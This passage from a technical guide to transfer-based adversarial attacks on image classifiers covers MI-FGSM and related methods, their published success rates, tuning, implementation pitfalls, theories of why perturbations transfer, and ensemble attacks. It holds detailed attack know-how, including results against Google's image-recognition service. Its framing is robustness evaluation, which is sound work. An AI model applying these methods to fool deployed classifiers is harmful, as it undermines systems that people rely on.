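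The I-FGSM change has an L2 norm of √80, or about 8.9, and the MI-FGSM change has an L2 norm of √144, or 12. FGSM would have used only the first gradient and produced (8, 8, −8), with an L2 norm of about 13.9.

With the same numbers, μ = 0.5 gives (4, 8, −4), because the last negative gradient is enough to reverse the first pixel's direction. Setting μ = 2 gives (8, 8, −8), the same as FGSM, because the first gradient determines the direction of every step.

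Fixing the gradients in advance makes the methods easy to compare, but in a real run each gradient depends on the image that the attack has reached. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM always take the same first step, so they get the same second gradient. Once their second steps differ, as they do here, they compute later gradients at different images, and their final images can be far apart.

### L2 budgets and targeted attacks

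For an L2 budget, the attacker drops the sign function and moves along the running sum itself, scaled to a fixed length:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

Each step has an L2 length of α = ε/T, so T steps cannot move the image by more than ε. Pixels with large gradients now move further than the rest. In the example, a budget of 8√3 (the L2 size of moving all three pixels by 8) gives a change of about (6.6, 11.2, −1.8). The second pixel, whose gradient was positive at every step, changes by well over 8. The single-step version is x′ = x + ε·∇L(x, y) / ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂.

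L2 budgets are easy to misread because the change they allow per pixel value depends on the size of the image. Dong and colleagues used a budget of 16√N, where N is the number of pixel values, which allows a typical change of 16 grey levels. Li and colleagues used a budget of 5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows a typical change of about 3.3 grey levels in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

A targeted attack uses the loss for the label the attacker wants, y*, and steps in the direction that lowers it:

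gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y*) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y*)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α·sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dong and colleagues did not attempt targeted transfer with a single substitute because it is much harder. Even with six substitutes at once and ε = 48, normally trained targets assigned the chosen label to only 11.4% to 17.6% of the MI-FGSM images.

### The original results

Dong and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. All seven of their networks classified every original image correctly, so the success rates don't include mistakes the networks would have made without an attack. They used ε = 16, T = 10 and μ = 1. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified when Inception v3 was the substitute. The last column covers three networks with ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial images crafted on both the network being trained and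 other networks.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 to 11.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 to 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 7.8 to 15.2 |

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the substitute every time. On every other network, I-FGSM did worse than FGSM, while MI-FGSM had roughly double I-FGSM's success rate. With the other three substitutes, MI-FGSM again beat both methods on every other network, and I-FGSM beat FGSM in only two cases, both with Inception v3 as the target. MI-FGSM more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate in 20 of the 24 pairs of substitute and target. With an L2 budget of 16√N, images crafted on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 41.0% of the time with the single-step method, 39.9% with the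 iterative method and 67.6% with momentum.

The three methods rank in the same order on newer networks, but the gaps are smaller. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses a ResNet-50 as the substitute and the same settings as Dong. Averaged over the seven other undefended networks, the success rates are 28.5% for FGSM, 19.6% for I-FGSM and 34.3% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM's advantage over FGSM is about 6 points, down from about 20 in the oldest comparison. Its success rate also varies widely between networks, from 57.9% on the convolutional VGG-16 to only 14.5% on ViT, a vision transformer.

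### Varying μ, T and ε

Dong and colleagues also varied one setting at a time, with Inception v3 as the substitute. As they raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, success on the other networks rose until μ reached about 1.0, then fell. The worked example suggests that both extremes do badly because μ = 0 gives I-FGSM and a large μ gives something close to FGSM. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the sweep with VGG-16 as the substitute and 10,000 images, and found the best results at 1.0 and 1.2.

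Raising ε from 1 to 40, with a fixed step of 1, increased the success rates of all three methods on ResNet-152 roughly in proportion, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest. MI-FGSM therefore needs to change the image less than the other two methods do to reach any given success rate.

The evidence on the number of steps is harder to interpret. As Dong's team increased T from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on the other networks gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They took this as proof that I-FGSM overfits, meaning it exploits quirks of the substitute that other networks don't share. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) held α constant instead of shrinking it as T grew, and found the opposite trend. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and ε = 16/255, more steps made I-FGSM transfer better, and with enough steps it overtook FGSM.

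Both results can be true because they depend on how α is set. When α = ε/T, adding steps makes each one smaller, so a pixel that sometimes reverses always finishes short of the ε limit. Extra steps of a fixed size can carry that pixel to the limit. If the four gradients in the worked example repeated, I-FGSM would push the third pixel from −4 to −8, and the L2 norm of the perturbation would rise from 8.9 to 11.3. So I-FGSM transfers poorly in the usual comparison at least partly because it stops early. Even after 20 steps of 1/255, though, the correct class had fallen on average only to about 15th place out of 1,000 on the target models.

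MI-FGSM can become less effective with too many steps. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, found that momentum methods with a fixed step size did worse with 50 steps than with 10. With μ = 1, the fiftieth gradient is only one of fifty equally weighted terms in the sum, so it can hardly change the direction of any pixel. Gradually changing the step size, or resetting the sum to zero every few steps, raised the 50-step results to about the 10-step level or higher.

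Tuning can also shrink the apparent benefit of momentum. At the default ten steps, Zhang, Yao and Wang measured average success rates of 36.1% for I-FGSM and 55.6% for MI-FGSM. With the best settings for each, the rates were 51.6% and 56.7%, which cut momentum's advantage from 19.5 points to 5.1. They also attacked Google's image-recognition service with 100 images and five methods, including these two, and tuning raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 35.2%. A developer who tests only the default settings may therefore considerably underestimate how often a patient attacker could succeed.

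### Better directions or larger changes

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations for why momentum improves transfer. The main one is that there are small regions near an image where the substitute gives a wrong label but other networks do not. I-FGSM follows each new gradient and can easily get stuck in such a region, whereas MI-FGSM's steadier steps move the image past it. To support this, they measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, which is 1 when two point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when opposite. Averaged over 1,000 images, it was higher for MI-FGSM. In the worked example, the similarities between successive steps are −1/3, −1/3 and 1/3 for I-FGSM, and 1/3, 1/3 and 1 for MI-FGSM.

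This measurement confirms that momentum makes the steps steadier, which is almost guaranteed because each running sum includes all the gradients in the previous one. It doesn't show whether steadier steps help by avoiding poor local maxima. They may instead help by producing a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, an explanation the paper mentions in a single sentence. Pixel values that keep moving in the same direction end up further from where they started, and larger changes fool more networks.

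In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) took up this second idea. They measured the size of the changes by the root mean square error (RMSE), the L2 norm divided by √N, which can be read as the typical change to a pixel value. With the same nominal budget of ε = 16, PGD produced an RMSE of about 7, while PGD with momentum produced about 12.

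They then compared seven ways of updating the image, using four substitutes and nine targets. When they stopped every attack at the same loss on the substitute, the methods that made larger changes to the image generally transferred better. Here, momentum produced smaller changes than plain gradient steps and transferred less well. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded larger changes improved transfer for every method. When they tuned the attacks to reach an RMSE of 15, almost all of them transferred equally well.

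That last result is weaker than it looks. The RMSE cannot exceed 16 at this budget, so at 15 most pixels are already near the limit, and the attacks can differ in little except the direction in which they change each pixel. The size of the changes cannot be the whole explanation either, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, the most the budget permits, yet MI-FGSM beats it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues make the same argument from their finding that a long run of I-FGSM also beats FGSM. The most likely explanation is that MI-FGSM gains on I-FGSM partly by making larger changes, and on FGSM by choosing better directions.

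Larger changes may also be easier to see. Tao and colleagues crafted images on a ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255 and measured success rates on Inception v3 of 20.6% for I-FGSM and 36.8% for MI-FGSM. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the altered images with those of the originals, was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. This measure uses the features of an Inception network, so part of the increase may mean only that the images fool such networks better. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) argues against relying on the L-infinity bound alone and reports seven measures of visibility. RMSE is the best choice for an evaluator who wants just one more number besides ε, because it takes one line of code and does not depend on any network.

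### Settings in current use

Most papers still use Dong's settings, though several recent ones use smaller budgets.

| Benchmark or paper | ε | α | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2026), untargeted | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), targeted | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 300 |
| Tao and colleagues (2025) | 8/255 | 0.8/255 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues (2023) | 8/255 | 1/255 | 100 |

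At 16/255, a change is often visible on a plain background such as sky, and it can hide fine detail, so a classifier may fail because the picture is worse. For this reason, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 4/255 as its main budget for untargeted transfer. It keeps 16/255 for targeted transfer, because most targeted attacks have success rates of nearly 0% at 4/255.

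A sensible baseline is MI-FGSM with μ = 1, T = 10 and α = ε/T, run once at ε = 16/255 for comparison with published results and again at 8/255 or 4/255. The number of steps is worth checking because Suya and colleagues call the usual ten arbitrary and recommend running an attack until its success rate levels off. An evaluator who picks T by watching the success rate on the target uses information that a real attacker who sends no queries would lack. Choosing T on a third model avoids this. With α = ε/T, changing T changes the size of every step, so each new value of T requires a fresh run.

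### Errors that spoil a run

Several common mistakes let the program finish normally and produce images that look about right, and most of them weaken the attack.

The simplest mistake is a mismatch between ε and the pixel scale. Some image libraries store pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. With ε = 16 on a scale from 0 to 1, ε no longer limits the attack, which can turn every pixel black or white. With ε = 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 255, the largest possible change is 0.06 of a grey level, which vanishes when the program saves the image. The step size α must use the same scale as ε.

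Input normalisation causes subtler trouble. For most pretrained ImageNet networks, the program must subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation, commonly about 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. This step is separate from the L1 normalisation of the gradient. If the evaluator leaves it out, the substitute receives inputs unlike its training data, and its gradients are poor. If they include it but run the attack on the normalised values, a budget of 16/255 shrinks to about 3.6 grey levels in the real image. Clipping those values to the range from 0 to 1 is worse still, because they run from about −2.1 to 2.6 and the clip removes much of the image. It is safest to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values and the gradient passes through the normalisation automatically.

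The evaluator must also switch the substitute from training mode to evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout turns off a random set of the network's units on every pass, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network. Batch normalisation computes its averages from the current batch, so the gradient for one image depends on the other images in it. It also keeps updating its stored averages, which gradually changes the substitute. Some later attacks add dropout on purpose to imitate several substitutes at once, but a baseline should not include it by accident. Dropout in the target is worse because it causes errors unrelated to the attack.

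For the momentum update, the program must compute the gradient's L1 norm separately for each image. If it uses one norm for the whole batch, an image with large gradients changes how much each step contributes to the other images' momentum. The program must also reset g to zero before each new batch, or gradients from the previous batch will affect the first steps.

The last error occurs when saving the image. The attack works with fractions, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6 grey levels, so a pixel that started at 100 may end at 103.2. A program that tests such values directly is testing an image that an ordinary file can't store. Rounding usually makes little difference at ε = 16, but it matters more at ε = 4, where the largest rounding error, half a grey level, is an eighth of the budget.

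The program should round pixel values to the nearest whole number, but many conversions drop the fraction instead. A pixel that started at 100 and should end at 84 may be stored as 83.99999. Dropping the fraction turns it into 83, a change of 17, which exceeds the budget of 16. Rounding can also exceed the budget if ε is not a whole number of grey levels. For example, ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 7.65 levels, and a pixel changed by the full 7.65 rounds to a change of 8. The evaluator should choose a whole number of levels or clip again after rounding.

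The evaluator should save the adversarial images as PNG files, which preserve every pixel value, because JPEG compression alters them. The evaluator should then reload the files and find the largest pixel difference from the original images on the 0 to 255 scale. After ten steps of MI-FGSM, this difference should be exactly ε, because in almost any photograph at least one pixel moves the same way at every step. A smaller value suggests a scaling mistake, and a larger one means the clipping or rounding is wrong. The reloaded images should also fool the substitute about as often as they did before saving. The evaluator should show the target these reloaded images, not the arrays in memory.

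## Why images crafted on one model fool another

A change crafted on one model does far more damage to another than random noise of the same size, even if the two models agree only slightly. A linear classifier shows why.

### The linear calculation

Suppose the target's score is w·x, the sum of every pixel value times its weight. An attacker who knows the weights moves each pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Random sign noise also moves each pixel by ε, but up or down with equal probability. Its effects mostly cancel, leaving an average shift of zero and a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm.

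If all d weights have the same absolute size, the attacker's shift is √d times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the ratio is about 55. Weights drawn from a bell curve would give about 44. For the four-pixel cat-and-dog classifier the ratio is only 1.9, which is why one in sixteen random sign patterns flipped its answer.

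Now suppose the attacker has only a substitute model, and the signs of its weights match the target's on a share p of the pixels. Each match pushes the target's score toward the wrong label and each mismatch pushes it back, so with equal weights the shift is (2p − 1)ε‖w‖₁. If 55% of the signs match, the shift is 10% of the white-box shift, but about 5.5 times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise. If the original score is 5% of the white-box shift away from the boundary, the transferred change flips the label every time, while random noise flips it about three times in a thousand. On a 224 by 224 image, the same 55% match gives a shift of 39 standard deviations.

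A transfer attack needs a larger ε than a white-box attack. With 55% of the gradient signs right, it needs ten times the ε to reach the same decision boundary. Transfer attacks can still succeed because white-box attacks on undefended networks usually need only a small part of the ε allowed.

### Where the linear picture fails

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for this kind of calculation to explain adversarial examples. They attributed transfer to perturbations that line up with the models' weights. But if networks were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same at every step, and FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM would all produce the same image. The three methods' success rates differ widely because networks are not exactly linear.

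Many networks are piecewise linear: they apply a single linear formula within each of a vast number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and finds that it crosses many of these regions, packed more densely than along lines in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The paper also notes that Goodfellow's argument works under a weaker assumption, that the gradient stays reasonably constant along the line.

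Liu and colleagues computed the gradients of five ImageNet networks on the same images and found average cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.04 between networks. They concluded that the gradients were almost at right angles, and that Goodfellow's explanation does not hold for ImageNet.

In the linear approximation, a step of fixed L2 length along the substitute's gradient changes the target's loss by the white-box change multiplied by the cosine between the two models' gradients. Two random directions in an image with 150,528 values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.02 is nearly eight times as large. Real gradients have spatial patterns that make chance agreement larger, but the average cosine was positive for all ten pairs of networks.

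Cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 imply that a transfer attack needs 25 to 100 times the white-box budget. Liu's team found that changes with an RMSE of 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels always fooled the substitute but left the other networks at least 84% accurate. Changes of about 23 grey levels did transfer. These were roughly 15 to 19 times larger, so the linear estimate is somewhat too high. Gaussian noise of about 23 grey levels left the five networks between 67% and 86% accurate, compared with 7% to 25% for single-step images transferred from another network.

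### Similar boundaries and shared directions

To find out why images transfer despite such different gradients, Liu's team plotted the networks' decision boundaries, the borders between regions with different labels. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it, and marked where each of the five networks stopped giving the right label. The five boundaries nearly coincided, and all were closer to the original image along the gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16 also had a small hole near the original image where it alone gave a wrong label. Such holes fit Dong and colleagues' explanation for I-FGSM's poor transfer and may also be why the smallest changes rarely transfer.

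The plot shows one photograph and one plane out of a space with 150,528 dimensions. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also questions whether similar boundaries explain transfer at all. An altered image transfers exactly when the target model has a boundary between it and the original. Well-aligned boundaries make this more likely, but models with the same boundaries everywhere would give the same label to every image. Saying that models have similar boundaries near the test images therefore describes transfer more than it explains it.

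Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many harmful directions two networks share. Their method uses the fact that if a fraction *a* of the effect of a full step along the gradient is enough, up to 1/*a*² directions at right angles to one another can produce that effect. If the full step is five times as long as necessary, *a* is 1/5 and there are up to 25 such directions.

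In a test on MNIST digits with an L2 budget of 5, an average of 44.28 separate directions per image fooled the substitute when both models were fully connected networks, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. These counts depend heavily on the budget, because doubling it quadruples the number of directions in the formula.

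The same team measured the distances between the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine (another simple classifier) and a neural network. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either one. This was true in adversarial directions, in random directions and in the direction of the nearest image of another class.

Tramèr's team then used an undefended network as the substitute. In the harmful direction, its boundary was on average 1.64 from the original image. The gap to the target's boundary was 0.32 for an undefended target and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. Adding the gap to the distance gives 1.96 and 2.27. A budget of 5 is well above both, and they concluded that adversarial training had barely moved the boundary. With a budget of 2, adversarial training might have appeared to work, even with the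 same measurements.

### Gradient alignment and smoother substitutes

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the linear calculation into a formula that covers any pair of models with gradients. For an L2 budget ε,

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇L‖₂ · cos θ

Here ∇L is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. A white-box attack uses the target's gradient directly, so cos θ = 1, which gives the upper limit. The formula separates the target's sensitivity, ‖∇L‖₂, from how closely the substitute's gradient aligns with the target's, cos θ.

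A third quantity is how much the substitute's loss varies when the model is retrained on fresh data from the same source. If retraining moves the peaks of the loss, an attack that climbs one of them has probably found something peculiar to that substitute.

The main test used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images to train the target and a different 5,900 to train the substitute. It covered six types of classifier, each in a more complex and a simpler version. The simpler version usually had stronger regularisation, a training penalty that discourages large weights. One type, the random forest (many decision trees that vote on the label), has no gradients, so it served only as a target. In the other five types, the simpler version was harder to attack and made the better substitute. Higher alignment between the substitute's and target's gradients went with a higher error rate under transfer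 relative to the white-box error rate. Simple substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. Tests on Android malware gave similar results.

These models are small, and the finding about complexity applies only within one type of classifier. Images crafted on the simpler models also needed larger changes to fool those models, so some of the advantage may come from the size of the change, as it does with momentum.

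### Shared features in the data

Separately trained models may have similar gradients because they learn from the same patterns. Tramèr's team tested this explanation without using any model to craft the images. They averaged all the handwritten 3s and all the 7s separately, then shifted each digit towards the other class's average, with an L2 budget of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
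|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A person could still read the shifted digits, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. A direction taken from the data alone therefore reduced every model's accuracy, though it affected the convolutional network least.

They also showed that adversarial images may not transfer between two accurate models that rely on different features. On the ordinary digits, more than 60% of adversarial images transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. They then altered two centre pixels to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this clue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and tell the digits apart perfectly. Small changes still fooled each model, but the changes that fooled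 one no longer fooled the other.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a broader version of this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributing adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label but that people cannot interpret and tiny changes can reverse. In one experiment, they altered training images slightly towards a wrong class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The faint changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes, which other networks trained on similar data can also learn to use.

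*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the clean division between robust and non-robust features. It argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and it uses this overlap to make targeted attacks that transfer well. If that is right, a somewhat robust substitute can still expose weaknesses in an ordinary target.

Liu's ImageNet results offer some evidence of shared features. When a single-step image crafted on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 35% of the time. Random guesses among 1,000 classes would agree far less often. But large changes may create a visible pattern that several networks recognise. For another set of images crafted on VGG-16, the most common wrong label on four of the five networks was "jigsaw puzzle".

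### Flat regions of the loss

In a flat region, the loss is high at the altered image and stays high around it. If the target's loss is like a slightly shifted copy of the substitute's, an image on a narrow peak may miss the matching peak on the target, while an image in the middle of a plateau will probably still have a high loss there. The idea comes from training, where weights in flat parts of the loss often work better on new data.

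In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) maximize the average loss over points near the image, minus a penalty for the standard deviation of the loss at those points. They report that their attack finds flatter regions than two earlier attacks with the same purpose, and that it transfers better. However, the attack averages gradients from 20 nearby points at each step. Averaging alone could cancel some of the substitute model's quirks, so the results do not show that flatness caused the better transfer.

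*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes the results on flatness as conflicting. It cites a theoretical analysis by Fan and colleagues (2024), which found that flattening the loss around an adversarial image does not guarantee better transfer. The formula from Demontis's team suggests that this is because flatness describes the substitute's loss, while transfer also depends on the target's gradient. An image in a wide region of high loss on the substitute will not fool the target if the target's loss is low there.

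### What each explanation implies

The explanations overlap, but they imply different choices of substitute model and different reasons for using momentum. Most of these papers do not discuss momentum, so the last column follows from their arguments rather than from experiments.

| Explanation | Substitute to choose | Why momentum might help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar boundaries | One with boundaries close to the target's near the test images | Larger changes go further past the boundary |
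| Shared directions | One that shares many harmful directions with the target | Larger changes make more directions harmful |
| Gradient alignment | The one whose gradients have the highest cosine with the target's | The running sum may match the target's gradient better than any single gradient |
| Low complexity and variance | A strongly regularised one | The running sum smooths out bumps in the loss, so it should help most on a complex substitute |
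| Shared features | One trained on similar data in a similar way | The running sum favours patterns that raise the loss at every step |
| Flat regions | One with a smooth loss | Steadier steps carry the image past narrow peaks |

Liu's figures allow a rough test of gradient alignment on larger networks. For four of the five targets, the possible substitutes had different cosines. The most effective single-step images for each of those four came from the substitute with the highest cosine, or one tied for it. With a 100-step attack, this held for three of the four. The exception was ResNet-50, where VGG-16 did slightly better as a substitute than two better-aligned ResNets. Some of this could be luck, since the test used only 100 images and the cosines were rounded to two decimals. But the cosines that Liu's team used against Goodfellow's explanation are a reasonable guide to which substitute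 works best.

The same figures are evidence against the rule that a smaller network makes a better substitute. Images crafted on ResNet-152 were more effective against both VGG-16 and GoogLeNet than images crafted on the much shallower ResNet-50, in both the single-step and the 100-step attack. Demontis's team varied regularisation within small models rather than depth, so these figures don't refute their result, but an evaluator should not rely on it to choose a shallow network.

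Adversarially trained (robust) substitutes separate the effects of smoothness and alignment more clearly. Adversarial training tends to smooth the loss, so if smoothness or flatness alone explained transfer, robust substitutes should work better against every target. Djilani and colleagues found that robust substitutes improve transfer to robust targets but reduce it to a normally trained one. They also found that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust substitutes than with those of normal ones, even across architectures. Alignment therefore predicts this reversal. Part of the drop against the normal target may simply occur because robust substitutes are harder to fool in the first place.

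### Whether the evidence survives smaller budgets and stronger targets

Djilani's team object that researchers tested the main theories of transfer with very large perturbation budgets or on targets with weak or no defences. They recommend a perturbation budget of 4/255 and modern adversarially trained targets. They list ten theories and mark only two as tested with a strict enough budget, neither of which is among the explanations above.

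The list of perturbation budgets mixes different norms, which makes the budgets hard to compare. It gives Liu's budget as 23 under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, but Liu's team reported an RMSE of about 23. Converting each budget to the typical change per pixel value gives a better comparison.

| Experiment | Stated budget | Typical change, in grey levels | Target's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
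| Liu and colleagues, ImageNet | RMSE of about 23 | 23 | None |
| Tramèr and colleagues, counting directions on MNIST | L2 of 5 | 46 | None |
| Demontis and colleagues, alignment on MNIST | L2 of 1 | 9 | None |
| Ilyas and colleagues, ImageNet, as listed in *RobustBlack* | L2 of 3 | 2 | Adversarial training |
| Qiu and colleagues, ImageNet | L-infinity of 16/255 | at most 16 | None, and several older and newer defences |
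| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | L-infinity of 4/255 | at most 4 | None, and recent adversarial training |

The objection applies most clearly to the experiments by Liu's and Tramèr's teams. It is weak against the work on non-robust features, where an L2 budget of 3 is spread over some 150,000 pixel values, so the average change to each is small. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a person can still read them after changes that would ruin a photograph.

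Some predictions still hold under the stricter conditions. At 4/255, robust substitutes still work better than normal ones against robust targets, as gradient alignment and shared features both imply. Modern adversarial training also greatly reduces transfer from normal substitutes. This fits both the idea that such training makes a network rely less on fragile features and the formula's prediction that a target with smaller gradients is harder to attack.

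Tramèr's conclusion that adversarial training hardly moves the decision boundary does not apply to these targets. His team tested an early form of adversarial training on images of digits, and allowed perturbations large enough to cross the boundary even if it had moved.

Djilani's team also try to work out which mechanisms still operate at 16/255 by assigning each attack to a theory. They count the success of Square Attack and SignFlip as evidence that models have similar decision boundaries. But both attacks query the target itself and use no substitute, so their success cannot show that two models share a boundary. TREMBA, which also still worked, combines substitutes with queries, so it isn't a clean test of transfer either.

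The predictions about complexity, shared directions and flatness still need to be tested at a perturbation limit of 4/255, changing one factor at a time. To test flatness, an evaluator would compare images that differ in flatness but have the same loss on the substitute, the same RMSE and the same number of gradient computations. To test complexity, they would vary the regularisation of one modern architecture while keeping its depth and training data fixed.

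None of these papers directly tests the claim that momentum improves alignment with the target model. Dong and colleagues found that successive MI-FGSM perturbations point in more similar directions, but did not show that those directions align better with it. If each gradient had a cosine of 0.02 with the target's gradient and the rest of it were independent noise, a sum of ten such gradients would have a cosine of about 0.06, three times as high. Successive gradients on nearby images are not independent, so the real gain is probably smaller.

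An evaluator who owns the target model can measure how closely the substitute's gradients align with the target's. At each step of MI-FGSM, they compute the target's gradient at the current image and its cosine similarity to both the substitute's current gradient and the running sum of the substitute's gradients. This is only a diagnostic, since a real attacker could not compute the target's gradient. If the running sum is no better aligned with the target's gradient than the current gradient is, momentum probably helps mainly by making larger changes to the image.

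## Strengthening the attack with more substitutes and later methods

An image crafted on one substitute may exploit a weakness that no other network shares. An evaluator can reduce this risk by attacking several substitutes at once or by changing how MI-FGSM computes its gradient. Most of these improvements need more gradient computations than plain MI-FGSM, which needs one per step. These computations take up nearly all of an attack's running time, so the number of gradients per step is a simple way to compare how long attacks take.

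### Attacking several substitutes at once

In an ensemble attack, the attacker looks for one altered image that fools several substitutes at once. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining K substitutes, each of which averages a different quantity. Substitute k has weight wₖ in the average, and the weights add up to 1.

Logits: l(x) = Σ wₖ·lₖ(x), and L = −log softmax(l(x))[y]

Probabilities: p(x) = Σ wₖ·pₖ(x), and L = −log p(x)[y]

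Losses: L = Σ wₖ·Lₖ(x, y)

Here lₖ(x) is the list of logits from substitute k, softmax turns logits into probabilities, and [y] picks out the entry for the correct class. The rest of MI-FGSM stays the same, with one combined gradient and one running sum. Each step needs a gradient through every substitute, so three substitutes take three times as much computation as one.

Each substitute's influence on the direction of the attack depends on whether the attacker averages losses, probabilities or logits. Suppose two cat-and-dog substitutes both label an image "cat", one with a score of 9 and the other with a score of 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is about 0.0001 for the confident substitute and 0.27 for the other. The less confident substitute therefore has about 2,200 times as much influence with averaged losses, and about 1,600 times as much with averaged probabilities.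 In both cases, the confident substitute has almost no influence at first. With averaged logits, the combined score is 5, and lowering either score by 1 has the same effect, so the attack works on both substitutes from the first step.

Averaging logits has a weakness too, because it can hide a substitute that the attack has failed to fool. If the two substitutes' scores reach −9 and 1, the average is −4 and the combined label is "dog", although the second substitute still classifies the image as "cat". An evaluator should therefore check the success rate on each substitute separately.

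For their main test, Dong and colleagues took four normally trained ImageNet networks, held one out as the target, and ran MI-FGSM on the other three together with equal weights, using ε = 16 and ten steps. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the held-out network, next to the best result from any single substitute.

| Held-out target | Best single substitute | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
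|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 62.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Averaging logits worked best every time, but even averaging losses beat the best single substitute by at least 10 points. The extra substitutes helped about as much as momentum did. I-FGSM, which has no momentum, fooled Inception v3 72.1% of the time with three substitutes and averaged logits, slightly more often than MI-FGSM did with the best single substitute.

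The same team also held out, one at a time, the networks with ensemble adversarial training, which had resisted attacks from single substitutes. They attacked the other six networks together for 20 steps, and 40.3% of the resulting images fooled one adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 21.7% for the best single substitute. The success rates against the other two adversarially trained targets were 37.6% and 23.3%. However, two of the six substitutes had the same kind of adversarial training as the target, so these results assume that an attacker can obtain models similar to the defended one.

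### The NIPS 2017 competition

Ensemble MI-FGSM became well known through a contest at NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The contest had tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers supplied 5,000 images similar to ImageNet's and chose an ε between 4 and 16. Each attack produced one altered version of each image, and the organisers ran these through every submitted defence to score the entries.

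Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1. Seven networks had equal weight and the eighth had a quarter of that. The targeted entry used two networks and 40 steps when ε was below 8, and five networks and 20 steps otherwise.

The contest tested attacks more realistically than most papers do, because the attackers did not choose the defences. It also produced a standard dataset, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues still uses 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images of this kind.

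### Random resizing and padding

Researchers have since published more than a hundred transfer attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) groups them by whether they change the input data, the model, the loss or the optimisation. Wang and colleagues use six categories, including separate ones for ensembles and for generators that produce the perturbation directly. The four methods described here change the input, the optimisation or the loss, and all can run inside MI-FGSM's loop.

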